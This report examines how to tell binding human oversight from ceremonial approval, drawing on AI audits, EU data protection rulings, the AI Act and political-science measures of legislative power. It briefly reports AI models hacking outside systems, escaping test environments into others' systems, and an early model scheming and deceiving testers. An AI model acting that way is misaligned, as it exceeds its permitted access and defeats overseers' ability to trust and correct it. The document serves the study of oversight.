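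In a safety framework, a company says what it intends to do, such as delay a release if a model gets certain test results. Publishing it helps outsiders mainly by putting the promise on record, so they can compare it with what the company does later.

Incident reports are more informative because they concern things that went wrong. But they go to state officials, and the reporting deadline runs only from when somebody at the company recognises an incident. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which even the smallest of those developers takes in within a day. The fine is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company with an expensive launch at stake, although the publicity might.

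### Who chooses the auditor, and what the public sees

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. This doesn't make an audit worthless, since companies also pay for audits of their financial accounts. It matters more who inside the company can end the contract. An auditor that answers to the independent board committee has less to fear from an executive trying to meet a launch date than an auditor that answers to that executive. An observer should also find out how much of the auditor's income comes from the company and whether the auditor has sold it other services. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates controls it helped to design.

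A company has a bigger advantage if it can both choose its auditor and keep unwelcome reports private. Suppose half of all companies have adequate controls, and a strict auditor passes 90% of those companies and 20% of the rest. If a company hires one such auditor and publishes the result either way, a pass means there is an 82% chance that its controls are adequate (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)).

Now suppose that each company hires three equally strict auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. A company with inadequate controls has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting at least one pass, while one with adequate controls almost always gets one. The chance that a company with a published pass has adequate controls is now only 67%. If readers learned that the other two auditors had failed the company, that chance would fall to 7%. In practice, auditors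 who rely on the same company documents will make some of the same mistakes, so hiring more of them would improve an inadequate company's chance of a pass by less. But hiding failed audits can still make a published pass less reliable, even if every auditor is strict and honest.

The simplest protection is an agreement, signed before the work starts, that the auditor may publish its main findings without the company's consent. The company can still ask the auditor to remove details that would help a hacker or a competitor, if the auditor says publicly what kind of material is missing and whether leaving it out changes the conclusion. If a contract lets the company veto the report, readers should not infer anything from the auditor's silence.

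The auditor also needs access to more than the finished model. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If that is right, an auditor who only tested the models could have found the dangerous behaviour but not the ignored warnings. To find the warnings, the auditor would need to read internal messages and interview staff without their managers present.

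Cottiero (2021) notes in *Not Free or Credible* that election observers examine voter registration, media coverage and the behaviour of the security forces in the days or months before a vote, as well as the final count. For an AI company, the equivalent is the period before the release meeting, when staff choose the tests and decide which results to pass on.

It also matters whether the auditor or the company picks the evidence. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. An auditor who receives only the files on those four cases can judge how well the company responded, but would need to search the logs freely to look for other cases.

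### Two outside reviews

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. The report is a useful test case because METR disclosed the conditions it worked under.

METR was fairly independent financially. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. It had better access to GPT-5 than most outside testers get. OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, the working notes the model writes before answering. OpenAI also answered questions about how it trained the model, though METR had to rely on those answers being true.

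The review's weak point was METR's limited right to publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which METR said wasn't the case for any other report on its website. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it had examined. Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered that conclusion, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the approval requirement. But readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved an equally frank report that advised against the release. The review is therefore better evidence about GPT-5 than about OpenAI's willingness to accept criticism.

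The second review did produce a bad finding. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version internally or publicly. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025, said it had since fixed the problem, and released a later version.

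This shows that an outside tester was willing to give Anthropic an unwelcome answer, and that Anthropic was willing to publish it. Neither would happen with a zombie monitor. However, Anthropic lost little by following the advice, because it applied to an unfinished version that the company could keep training. Readers also had to rely largely on Anthropic's own judgment that the final model was better. The evidence would be stronger if an outside auditor found a serious fault in a finished model with a launch date, the developer postponed the launch, and the same auditor then tested the model again.

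## How courts and regulators test for real human involvement

A company can refuse to tell an auditor how its reviewers work, but refusing to tell a judge may lose it the case. European judges have had to ask because data protection law is stricter about decisions that software makes alone, so a company accused of automating a decision can defend itself by pointing to the employee who approved it.

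### The rule against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job or being refused a loan would usually qualify. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the chance to contest the decision and have a human step in.

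Article 22 would be easy to avoid if any signature counted as human involvement. EU regulators addressed this in guidance finalised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the human's part can't be merely symbolic, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance also expects the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement.

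That example is close to the definition of ceremonial approval. But authority and competence describe the reviewer, and a company can document both without showing that anyone opened a file.

### Two employees in Kraków

Four Uber drivers learned from messages in their app that the company had closed their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, arguing that software had dismissed them.

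Uber replied that the software only flagged cases, and that a specialised team then investigated each one. The company said its internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's findings, and that two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the human involvement was meaningful.

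On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* quotes its finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber also hadn't explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the Kraków team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

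The two courts considered much the same procedure, but the second wanted evidence that people had followed it. Uber could have supported its case with dated case notes, or with a count of the drivers its staff had cleared after the software flagged them. The ruling shows that the company, which holds the records, can lose if it doesn't produce them. An outside observer of an AI company can reasonably adopt the same rule. The ruling doesn't prove that the reviewers never looked at the files, and Uber still maintains that its human review was meaningful.

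The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible to the court that a human had really intervened. An interview is better evidence than a protocol, since it gives the reviewer a chance to hear information the software lacked. But an interview is still a low standard, because an employee could hold it after making up their mind, or have no power to act on what the driver said.

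The fourth driver also failed to get information about how the decision was made, because the court found human involvement in his case. It read the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions as covering only fully automated ones. Metikoš criticises this reading and notes that the Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. Under the narrow reading, someone who suspects that a review was ceremonial may need the information to prove it, but the company can cite that same review as grounds for withholding it.

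The court's two related rulings on the same day are less useful on human review because they dealt mainly with drivers' requests for data from Uber and its competitor Ola. Ola had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions. In 2021, a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision, an order that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first Dutch recognition of a right to such an explanation. In Uber's case, the court treated ride pricing as significant because a long series of small decisions determined a driver's income, even though each fare, viewed separately, would have seemed too minor to need a human.

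Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records an October 2023 court decision that cost Uber €584,000 in penalties.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies ever automating permanent removals, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the company will appeal and that only one GDPR fine has been larger.

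The regulator's case was simpler than the drivers' because, according to the regulator, there was no reviewer whose work it had to assess. A company worried about a similar fine could hire a reviewer, but under the 2023 ruling that may not be enough.

### When a person follows the score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only a general description and said the rest was a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, so Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA.

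The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on December 7, 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice worried that without this ruling, people would be unable to get an explanation of their score, because the bank couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to. It largely followed the opinion of its Advocate General, a legal adviser to the court. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts his view that a score could predetermine the bank's decision to such an extent that the later human step was purely formal.

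This test is better than the one in the guidance because it concerns what people do with the machine's output. A loan officer with full authority, ten years' experience and a clear job description may still refuse everyone with a poor score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the scoring would then count as an automated decision despite the officer's qualifications.

The court didn't define "strongly", and an agreement rate alone can't show whether officials rely on a tool that much. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If such a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95% of cases. An officer who overrides 5% of its ratings at random will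 agree with it just as often, but will catch only about 5% of its errors.

A bank could test how much its loan officers rely on a credit score by changing the score and leaving the rest of the application alone. Suppose it gives two groups of officers copies of the same 100 old applications, with good scores for one group and poor scores for the other. Some decisions should differ, since a score is legitimate evidence. If 90 differ, even for applicants with high incomes and no debts, the officers are adding very little. If 20 differ, they are probably weighing the other evidence. No court has required an experiment like this, but it would show whether the decisions draw strongly on the score, which is the issue in the SCHUFA ruling.

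### Britain's newer rules and an older duty

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The replacement, Articles 22A to 22D, took effect on February 5, 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

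Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which partly overlaps with the question in SCHUFA. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C, set out in Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires the organisation to tell people about automated decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

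Britain's new rules may reduce the temptation to hire a nominal reviewer. An organisation there can now automate most decisions openly if it provides the safeguards, so a nominal reviewer mainly lets it avoid providing them. In the EU, by contrast, adding a human can make an otherwise forbidden automated decision lawful.

Article 22D lets a British government minister make regulations declaring that a given kind of human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to exclude batch approvals like the ones at Cigna, but could also declare that a quick glance is enough. A review could therefore meet the legal definition without affecting any decisions.

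For now, organisations have to rely on the Information Commissioner's Office's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator published it on March 31 and closed the consultation on May 29, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Another firm, Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. The draft keeps the regulator's long-standing view that human involvement must be active, and that the reviewer must be able to change the result before it takes effect.

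Many employers don't seem to meet that standard. The ICO talked to more than 30 of them about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's summary. These employers weren't a random sample, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is nationally.

British officials also have an older duty, whether or not a computer is involved, to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned its predecessor's plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, using a power he had only if the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him, and Lord Diplock explained that a court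 must ask whether the minister had met both parts of this duty.

An official who stops someone's benefits because a program flagged them could fail this test. If the flag came from a mismatch between two income records, a reasonable step might be to check that both records belonged to the same person. The duty concerns what the official did before deciding, so a job title or the power to override the program isn't enough.

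It has two large limits. It binds only public bodies, so it wouldn't help a driver dismissed by Uber. Judges also leave officials to decide how much to investigate, and intervene only when no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An official who investigates competently but misses the error can still have acted lawfully.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk and autonomy. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify.

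The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

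The first and third are mostly about information. A hiring program that ranks applicants from 1 to 100 wouldn't meet them if the recruiter couldn't tell what the ranking measured or that the program was unreliable for people with foreign degrees. The fourth is about power over one result, and the fifth is about power over the whole system. A recruiter who can move one applicant up the list but can't switch off a program that is rejecting everyone over 50 has the power described in the fourth but not the fifth.

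Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think its clause on automation bias is badly aimed, because the duty to enable awareness falls on the developer, but the causes also include workload, motivation and office management, which the organisation using the system controls. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't give it the same explicit duty about automation bias.

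The clause is also hard to enforce. Proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision was, and many decisions, such as whom to hire, have no agreed answer. A developer could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on that bias.

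Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is better than two signatures because the second reviewer can't simply copy the first. But both reviewers still see the same match, so they may make the same mistake.

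None of this binds companies yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) gives December 2027 as the deadline for most companies to comply. No court has therefore had to decide what counts as effective oversight under Article 14, or whether a warning label is enough.

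### Comparing the legal tests with the four links

The European Data Protection Supervisor sets a higher standard than most of these rules. Its 2025 paper calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The paper adopts the four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. It expressly offers no legal interpretation, so nobody can sue for breaching it, but its cases show how oversight can meet a formal requirement and still fail.

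In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Staff could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to validate the notices, but their targets rewarded volume. An inspector checking whether employees had the power to object would have found that power in both cases.

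The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. This challenges any test based on competence and authority, because these professionals were making decisions in their own field.

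Set against the four links, the legal tests cover a good deal of ground but measure very little:

| Link | What the legal tests examine | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| The case reaches the overseer in time | Whether a person took part before the decision | The share of harmful decisions that a person saw |
| The overseer recognises it | Qualifications, information considered, awareness of automation bias | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
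| The overseer objects | Authority to disagree, and how closely decisions follow a score | What happens to employees who object |
| The objection stops it | Power to change a decision or stop the system | Whether refused cases go ahead by another route |

The biggest omission, in the second row, is that none of these rules sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors or requires an organisation to find out its own rate. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the system is, but it has no matching requirement for the people who are supposed to correct it. A bank may therefore know that its software is wrong in 4% of cases without knowing whether its staff notice half of those errors or one in fifty.

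Courts can't easily fill the gap. A judge normally has to decide what happened to particular people, and can't run an experiment on a company's reviewers. In the Uber case, the judges looked for signs that someone had engaged with the drivers' accounts. Those signs would be useful evidence even if the company also had to report an error rate, because a team with a low overall error rate may still have ignored one driver.

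A regulator is in a better position to ask for measurements. It could mix 50 real fraud cases with 50 in which the software's suspicion had an innocent explanation, such as a faulty GPS signal that made a driver seem to take impossible detours, and send them to a team like the one in Kraków. If the team closed 48 of the innocent accounts, its qualifications and two-person rule would give little assurance that its review was real. Laux and Ruschemeier's objection would still apply to decisions without a right answer, but many errors, including mistaken identities and misread records, are plain once someone looks.

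The European Data Protection Supervisor comes close to recommending this. It suggests regular external audits and planted fake threats like those used to test airport screeners, and it relays a proposal by Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. If a legislature adopted that proposal, a company could no longer defend its review process just by describing it, because it would also have to publish test results.

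### Promises of human control

Governments have also promised human control without giving anyone a way to check it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

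"Involved" and "under human control" are different promises. An officer who approves a strike after twenty seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. Neither government specified which decisions it meant or what the human must do. A driver who doubts that anyone reviewed his case can take Uber to court, but nobody can take either army to court over a similar doubt.

Verification would be hard even if both governments wanted it. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval during an inspection can fire without it after a software update. The two armies could still tell each other which decisions require approval, who gives it and how long that person normally has, without revealing targets. They could also run exercises in which some of the machine's recommendations are deliberately wrong, though neither is likely to show a rival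 how often its officers missed the errors.

An earlier promise was more precise, though it also came with no means of verification. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials in either country who saw a plan to automate that decision would know that it broke the promise.

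## Combining the indicators into a verdict

After studying an approval process, an observer may have an inventory of decisions, a catch rate from planted cases, some interviews and a handful of refusals. Some of this evidence will look good and some bad. Political scientists have a similar problem when they assess a parliament's power, and they have tried several scoring methods.

### How political scientists score a parliament

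The simplest way to combine indicators is a checklist. *The Fish-Kroenig Legislative Powers Survey* (2016) lists 32 yes-or-no items, such as whether the legislature can investigate the chief executive, whether it is safe from dissolution, and whether it controls the money for its own operations. Every item counts equally, so a personal secretary for each member adds as much to a legislature's score as the power to investigate the chief executive.

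Critics objected to this, and *Measuring legislative power*, by Chernykh, Doyle and Power, used a 2014 survey of 296 political scientists to weight each power separately. Better weights solve only part of the problem, because enough minor powers can still make up for the lack of a vital one.

Formal powers may also be weak in practice. *Contested or established* (Wilson and Woldense, 2019) tracked 16 powers in 181 countries from 1900 to 2017. Where the law let the legislature dismiss the executive, experts thought an attempt would probably succeed in only about 60% of cases, compared with about 86% where the law let the executive dissolve the legislature. Someone who scores an AI company from its charter may therefore overestimate the overseers' power more than the executives'.

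Wilson and Woldense also found that legislatures in the least democratic third of cases had 3.7 of the 16 powers on average, mostly basic ones such as passing laws and introducing bills. The power to investigate the executive became common only in the most democratic third. By analogy, the right to sign off on a release is weak evidence of an overseer's strength, and the ability to open an investigation is better evidence.

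To measure this ability, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks country experts how likely it is that a legislative body would investigate and reach an unfavourable finding if the executive did something unconstitutional, illegal or unethical. The five possible answers range from "extremely unlikely" to "certain or nearly certain". Experts can answer even for a year in which the executive did nothing wrong. V-Dem also asks whether opposition parties can investigate against the governing party's wishes, and whether legislators' benefits depend on "remaining in good standing with an outside authority".

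An observer could ask a similar question about an AI company. If its next model had a serious fault that couldn't be fixed before the announced launch date, how likely is it that reviewers would find the fault and the company would delay the launch?

The quality of the answers depends on who gives them. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem looks for at least five experts per question, most of them nationals or residents of the country. It rejects people with close ties to political parties or senior officials, keeps the experts' names secret, and asks how confident they are in each rating. Some experts rate more than one country, which helps V-Dem tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or a badly governed country.

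Most of this would work for AI companies too, but finding experts would be harder. Thousands of people follow a country's politics, while perhaps a few dozen know how a particular company reviews its releases. Most of those people work there, own its shares or have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Expert judgement or countable facts

Political scientists disagree about how far to trust such ratings. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, call a measure objective if qualified experts with the same information would reach the same conclusion. Such experts would usually agree on whether a ruling party lost an election, but often not on whether the election was "free and fair".

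The choice matters because expert ratings show a modest worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade, while the countable facts Little and Meng examined show almost none. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and leaders have not evaded term limits more often. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have read so much about threats to democracy that they began rating every country more harshly, or that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the counts miss. They think the first explanation accounts for at least some of the gap.

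*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) replies on behalf of V-Dem that supposedly objective measures also contain hidden judgements. It adds that elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the press and civil society, and that election results don't capture this well. But another reply, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used observable facts to predict expert scores and found no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy.

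In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested the charge of pessimism on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked a random half about the world before asking about their own country. This group rated democracy in their own countries at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the rest, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement). That difference could easily be chance, although the same prompt made experts significantly more pessimistic about their country's restaurants.

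This is decent evidence that a passing mood doesn't distort experts' ratings much. It is weaker evidence against a slow change in standards, because one survey question can't reproduce the effect of ten years of alarming headlines, which both groups had presumably read.

Both problems could affect scores for AI oversight. Experts may mark down every company after a widely reported accident at one. A company that knows observers are counting overruled objections may stop overruling reviewers and give them less time instead. Observers should therefore collect both expert ratings and counts. If experts rate a company lower than the counts suggest, observers can ask them which events they have in mind. If the experts describe specific incidents, the counts have probably missed something. If they can't, their ratings more likely reflect a general mood.

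To check the counts, two people should separately decide from the same files which refusals were costly and which changes were substantial. If they often disagree, the count depends partly on judgement, and the observer should publish both counts.

### The indicators

Rows marked with an asterisk borrow an indicator from research on parliaments.

| Link | Indicator | Evidence needed | If approval binds | If approval is ceremonial | Innocent explanation to exclude |
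|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the overseer in time | Coverage of high-stakes decisions | Inventory built from system logs, with times | Overseers see the most dangerous actions before they take effect | Overseers see mostly trivial actions, or see them too late | A real emergency left no time |
| | Control of the agenda* | Cases that overseers opened themselves | Overseers examine matters nobody submitted | Overseers see only what the operator sends | The operator already submits everything important |
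| Recognised | Catch rate | Planted cases with harmless twins | Reviewers reject most bad cases and few twins | Reviewers reject both equally rarely | The planted cases were unfairly obscure |
| | Time and attention | Review times, files opened | Harder cases take longer | Every case takes the same few seconds | Every case was simple |
| Objected to | Private doubts | Confidential interviews, internal messages | Serious doubts become formal objections | Serious doubts stay private | New evidence settled the doubt |
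| | Independence* | Contracts, budgets, later careers of objectors | The operator can't punish an objector | Pay and promotion depend on the operator's goodwill | Objectors left for unrelated reasons |
| Stopped by the objection | Costly refusals* | Dated objection, reply from someone who wanted to proceed | The operator gave up something it wanted | The operator obeys only when obeying is cheap | No bad proposal came up, or the objection was mistaken |
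| | Fate of refused cases | Later submissions and releases | The case stays stopped until someone fixes it | The case returns under another name | The operator fixed the fault and resubmitted |
| | Anticipated refusals* | First drafts, withdrawn proposals, reasons | Operators repair or drop bad proposals in advance | Bad first drafts go through unchanged | The first drafts were sound |

The analogy with parliaments is weakest for independence. A parliament that depends on the ruler for money is clearly compromised, but nearly every reviewer inside a company depends on that company for a salary. It is more useful to check whether the head of product or someone else controls the reviewers' pay. Control of the agenda also matters little for a user approving an agent's commands, because the user could in principle inspect anything on their own computer.

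### Why the links must be multiplied

Suppose an observer uses the evidence on two approval processes to score each link in them. Process A scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and B scores 1.0, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. B's reviewers are well informed and outspoken, but the operator they work for ignores nine in ten of their objections. Both processes average 0.75, but A stops about 31% of bad cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) and B stops only about 9%.

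Coppedge and colleagues say that multiplying is right if every attribute is necessary, because each one helps only as far as the others are present, and that averaging or adding is better if one attribute can substitute for another. They think both conditions are partly true of electoral democracy. Universal suffrage is worth little if the elections are fraudulent, but people who can't vote are still better off if they can protest and read independent newspapers. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy is therefore halfway between a weighted average and a product.

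The same compromise would give process A 0.53 and process B 0.42, which makes them look fairly similar. It is the wrong choice here because a strong link can't make up for a weak one when someone has to stop a bad case. However perceptive B's reviewers are, the operator goes ahead anyway. Raising B's last link from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the share of bad cases B stops from 9% to 45%.

Anticipated refusals are the exception, and the observer should add them to the product. If A's operator drops a fifth of its bad proposals because it expects them to be refused, A's total rises from 31% to about 45%.

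### A worked verdict

Larkfield is an invented company that builds AI models. A panel of reviewers must approve each model, but the chief executive can overrule them. The panel's log shows 15 approvals and no refusals in three years. Larkfield makes an entry only after any dispute is over, so the log is nearly useless for judging the panel.

The observer starts with Larkfield's system logs, which show that the company put 20 new models into use, including some used only by its own staff. The panel saw 15 of them beforehand. An outside tester then plants 40 errors in the evidence that reviewers receive. The reviewers catch 28 of the errors and wrongly flag only 3 of 40 matched harmless items.

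Internal messages show that reviewers had serious concerns on 12 occasions and formally objected on 8. Five of the objections would have delayed Larkfield by a few days at most, and it did what the reviewers asked. The other three threatened launch dates it had already announced. Larkfield postponed one launch. In the second case the chief executive overruled the panel, and in the third the company released the model as a "preview", which its rules didn't cover. The observer checks whether those two objections were mistaken and finds that customers later reported both faults.

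For a fault that threatens an announced launch, the scores are:

| Link | Evidence | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the panel in time | 15 of 20 models | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Recognised | 28 of 40 planted errors | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Objected to | 8 of 12 serious concerns | 67% | 39% to 86% |
| Stopped by the objection | 1 of 3 costly objections | 33% | 6% to 79% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives about 12%. Multiplying the four lowest figures gives less than 1%, and multiplying the four highest gives about 50%, but all four estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. A better method is to draw a plausible value for each link at random, multiply the four, and repeat thousands of times. If the observer began by treating every rate as equally likely, about 90% of the results would fall between 3% and 27%. V-Dem carries uncertainty into its indices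 in a similar way.

Larkfield has obeyed every objection about faults that are cheap to fix. If it always does, and the other links are the same, the process stops about 35% of those faults (range roughly 20% to 47%).

The observer can now give a two-part verdict. Larkfield's approval process has some effect on faults that are cheap to fix, though it misses most of them. It is close to ceremonial for faults that threaten an announced launch, since nearly three-quarters of those get through even at the top of the range. The second part depends on only three objections, so the observer should say what would change it. If Larkfield obeyed the next objection that threatened a launch, the estimate would rise from 12% to about 18%. If first drafts showed that its engineers had dropped one bad proposal in five because they expected the panel to object, it would rise to 29%.

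These ranges account only for chance variation in small samples. They don't account for planted errors that were too easy to catch or for staff who steer their worst proposals away from the panel, either of which would make the true figure lower. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as willing to object when a launch is at stake as when one isn't. If the four concerns that stayed private were all about announced launches, reviewers objected in only three of seven such cases, and the estimate falls from 12% to about 8%.

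### Calm periods

When a company has never faced a costly objection, an observer may be tempted to rely on a formal safeguard, such as an independent board or a reviewer's right of veto.

van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, gives a reason for caution. The study covers 50 episodes since 1990 in which an elected government began to weaken democracy. For each one, van Lit looked for a country in the same region that had closely resembled it on related institutions but did not decline, leaving one institution free to differ. To test whether a legislature's ability to investigate the executive matters, for example, the study pairs Hungary in 2004 and 2005 with Albania in 2013 and 2014. There were 21 such tests, and in none of them did a single formal institution reliably prevent decline. Lower ideological polarisation did seem to prevent it, in all six versions of the analysis.

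The samples were small, with 28 matched pairs in one test and 48 in another, so van Lit warns against treating an absence of evidence as proof that institutions don't matter. The finding on polarisation could be due to chance, since about one in 21 tests at the usual 5% threshold would look significant even if nothing had any effect. Companies also differ from countries in many ways. Still, the study is a reason to doubt a verdict that rests on one safeguard, and so is the arithmetic of the four links.

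van Lit also separates democracies that have survived a real threat from those that have never faced one. The second kind resemble a driver who wears no seatbelt but has never had an accident. Before an accident, nobody can tell from the driver's record whether they are safe or lucky.

An observer therefore needs a third verdict, "untested", for a process that has had no serious occasion to refuse. Scoring such a process at 0.5 would suggest knowledge that nobody has. It is better to give the last link a range from near zero to near one. If the other three links multiply to 35%, the process might then stop anywhere from almost none to about 35% of bad cases.

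Tests of oversight also become weaker evidence as they age. V-Dem rates how credible the threat of a referendum is by how recently one succeeded. The score stays at 1 for the first few years, then falls by 0.06 a year until it reaches 0.1, about 20 years after the vote. This rate is a convention, not a measurement, and it would be too slow for an AI company, which can replace most of its leaders in two years. If a previous chief executive obeyed a refusal that hurt the company, that is only weak evidence that the current one would. An observer should record the date of the last real test and check how many of the people involved still have the same jobs.

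### Staged indicators

Operators can fake the indicators of binding oversight once they know what observers look for. A company could propose a feature it never meant to release, have the panel refuse it, and announce the refusal. It could also ask a reviewer to raise a prepared objection at a meeting so the minutes show dissent.

Staging makes an indicator less informative even when a particular example is genuine. In the earlier example, a costly refusal raised the probability that a process is binding from 50% to 92%, because only 5% of ceremonial processes would produce one. If people learn that refusals count as evidence and stage them, so that 40% of ceremonial processes produce one, the same finding raises the probability to only 60%.

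The observer can look for signs that the operator wanted what it gave up. A company that meant to launch a product will usually have assigned engineers to it, reserved computing power and made promises to customers before the refusal. Faking all of that would waste nearly as much money and work as a real refusal. Dissent is easier to stage, but a real objection usually leaves messages from people who didn't expect it, and someone has to redo work.

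Keeping the criteria secret would be unfair to operators who want to improve, and probably impossible for long. The observer can publish them but choose at random, and without notice, which decisions to examine. An operator would then have to stage nearly all its decisions to be sure of a good result.

### Slow decline

An approval process can also weaken too gradually for any single assessment to detect. In the legislatures that Wilson and Woldense studied, about 86% of year-to-year declines involved the loss of just one power. Knutsen and colleagues report that V-Dem's ratings show little global trend from one year to the next, but that between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined and only 11 clearly improved.

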